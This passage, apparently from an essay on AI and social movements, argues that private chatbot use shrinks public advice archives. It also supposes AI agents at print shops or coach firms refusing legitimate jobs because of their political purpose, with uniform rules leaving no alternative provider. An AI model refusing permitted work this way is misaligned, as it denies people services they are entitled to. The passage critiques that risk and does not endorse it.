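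Knowledge outside movements could also shrink. Pattison and colleagues point out that people have long shared advice about unjust rules in public forums, where others can find it later. If they ask a chatbot privately instead, that archive stops growing, whether or not the chatbot helps. A refusal then does more harm, because people have less public advice to turn to.

AI agents could extend the problem from advice to action. An agent that takes orders for a print shop or books coaches could refuse a job because of what the leaflets or coaches are for. A student turned away by one printer in 1960 could try another, but trying another helps less if every printer in town uses an agent with the same rule.

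Movements can reduce this risk themselves by owning or controlling their AI infrastructure as far as possible, as the workshop's participants thought they should. That would keep S low even if A rose. Niederman's respondents wanted much the same for their digital tools, but most still used commercial software.
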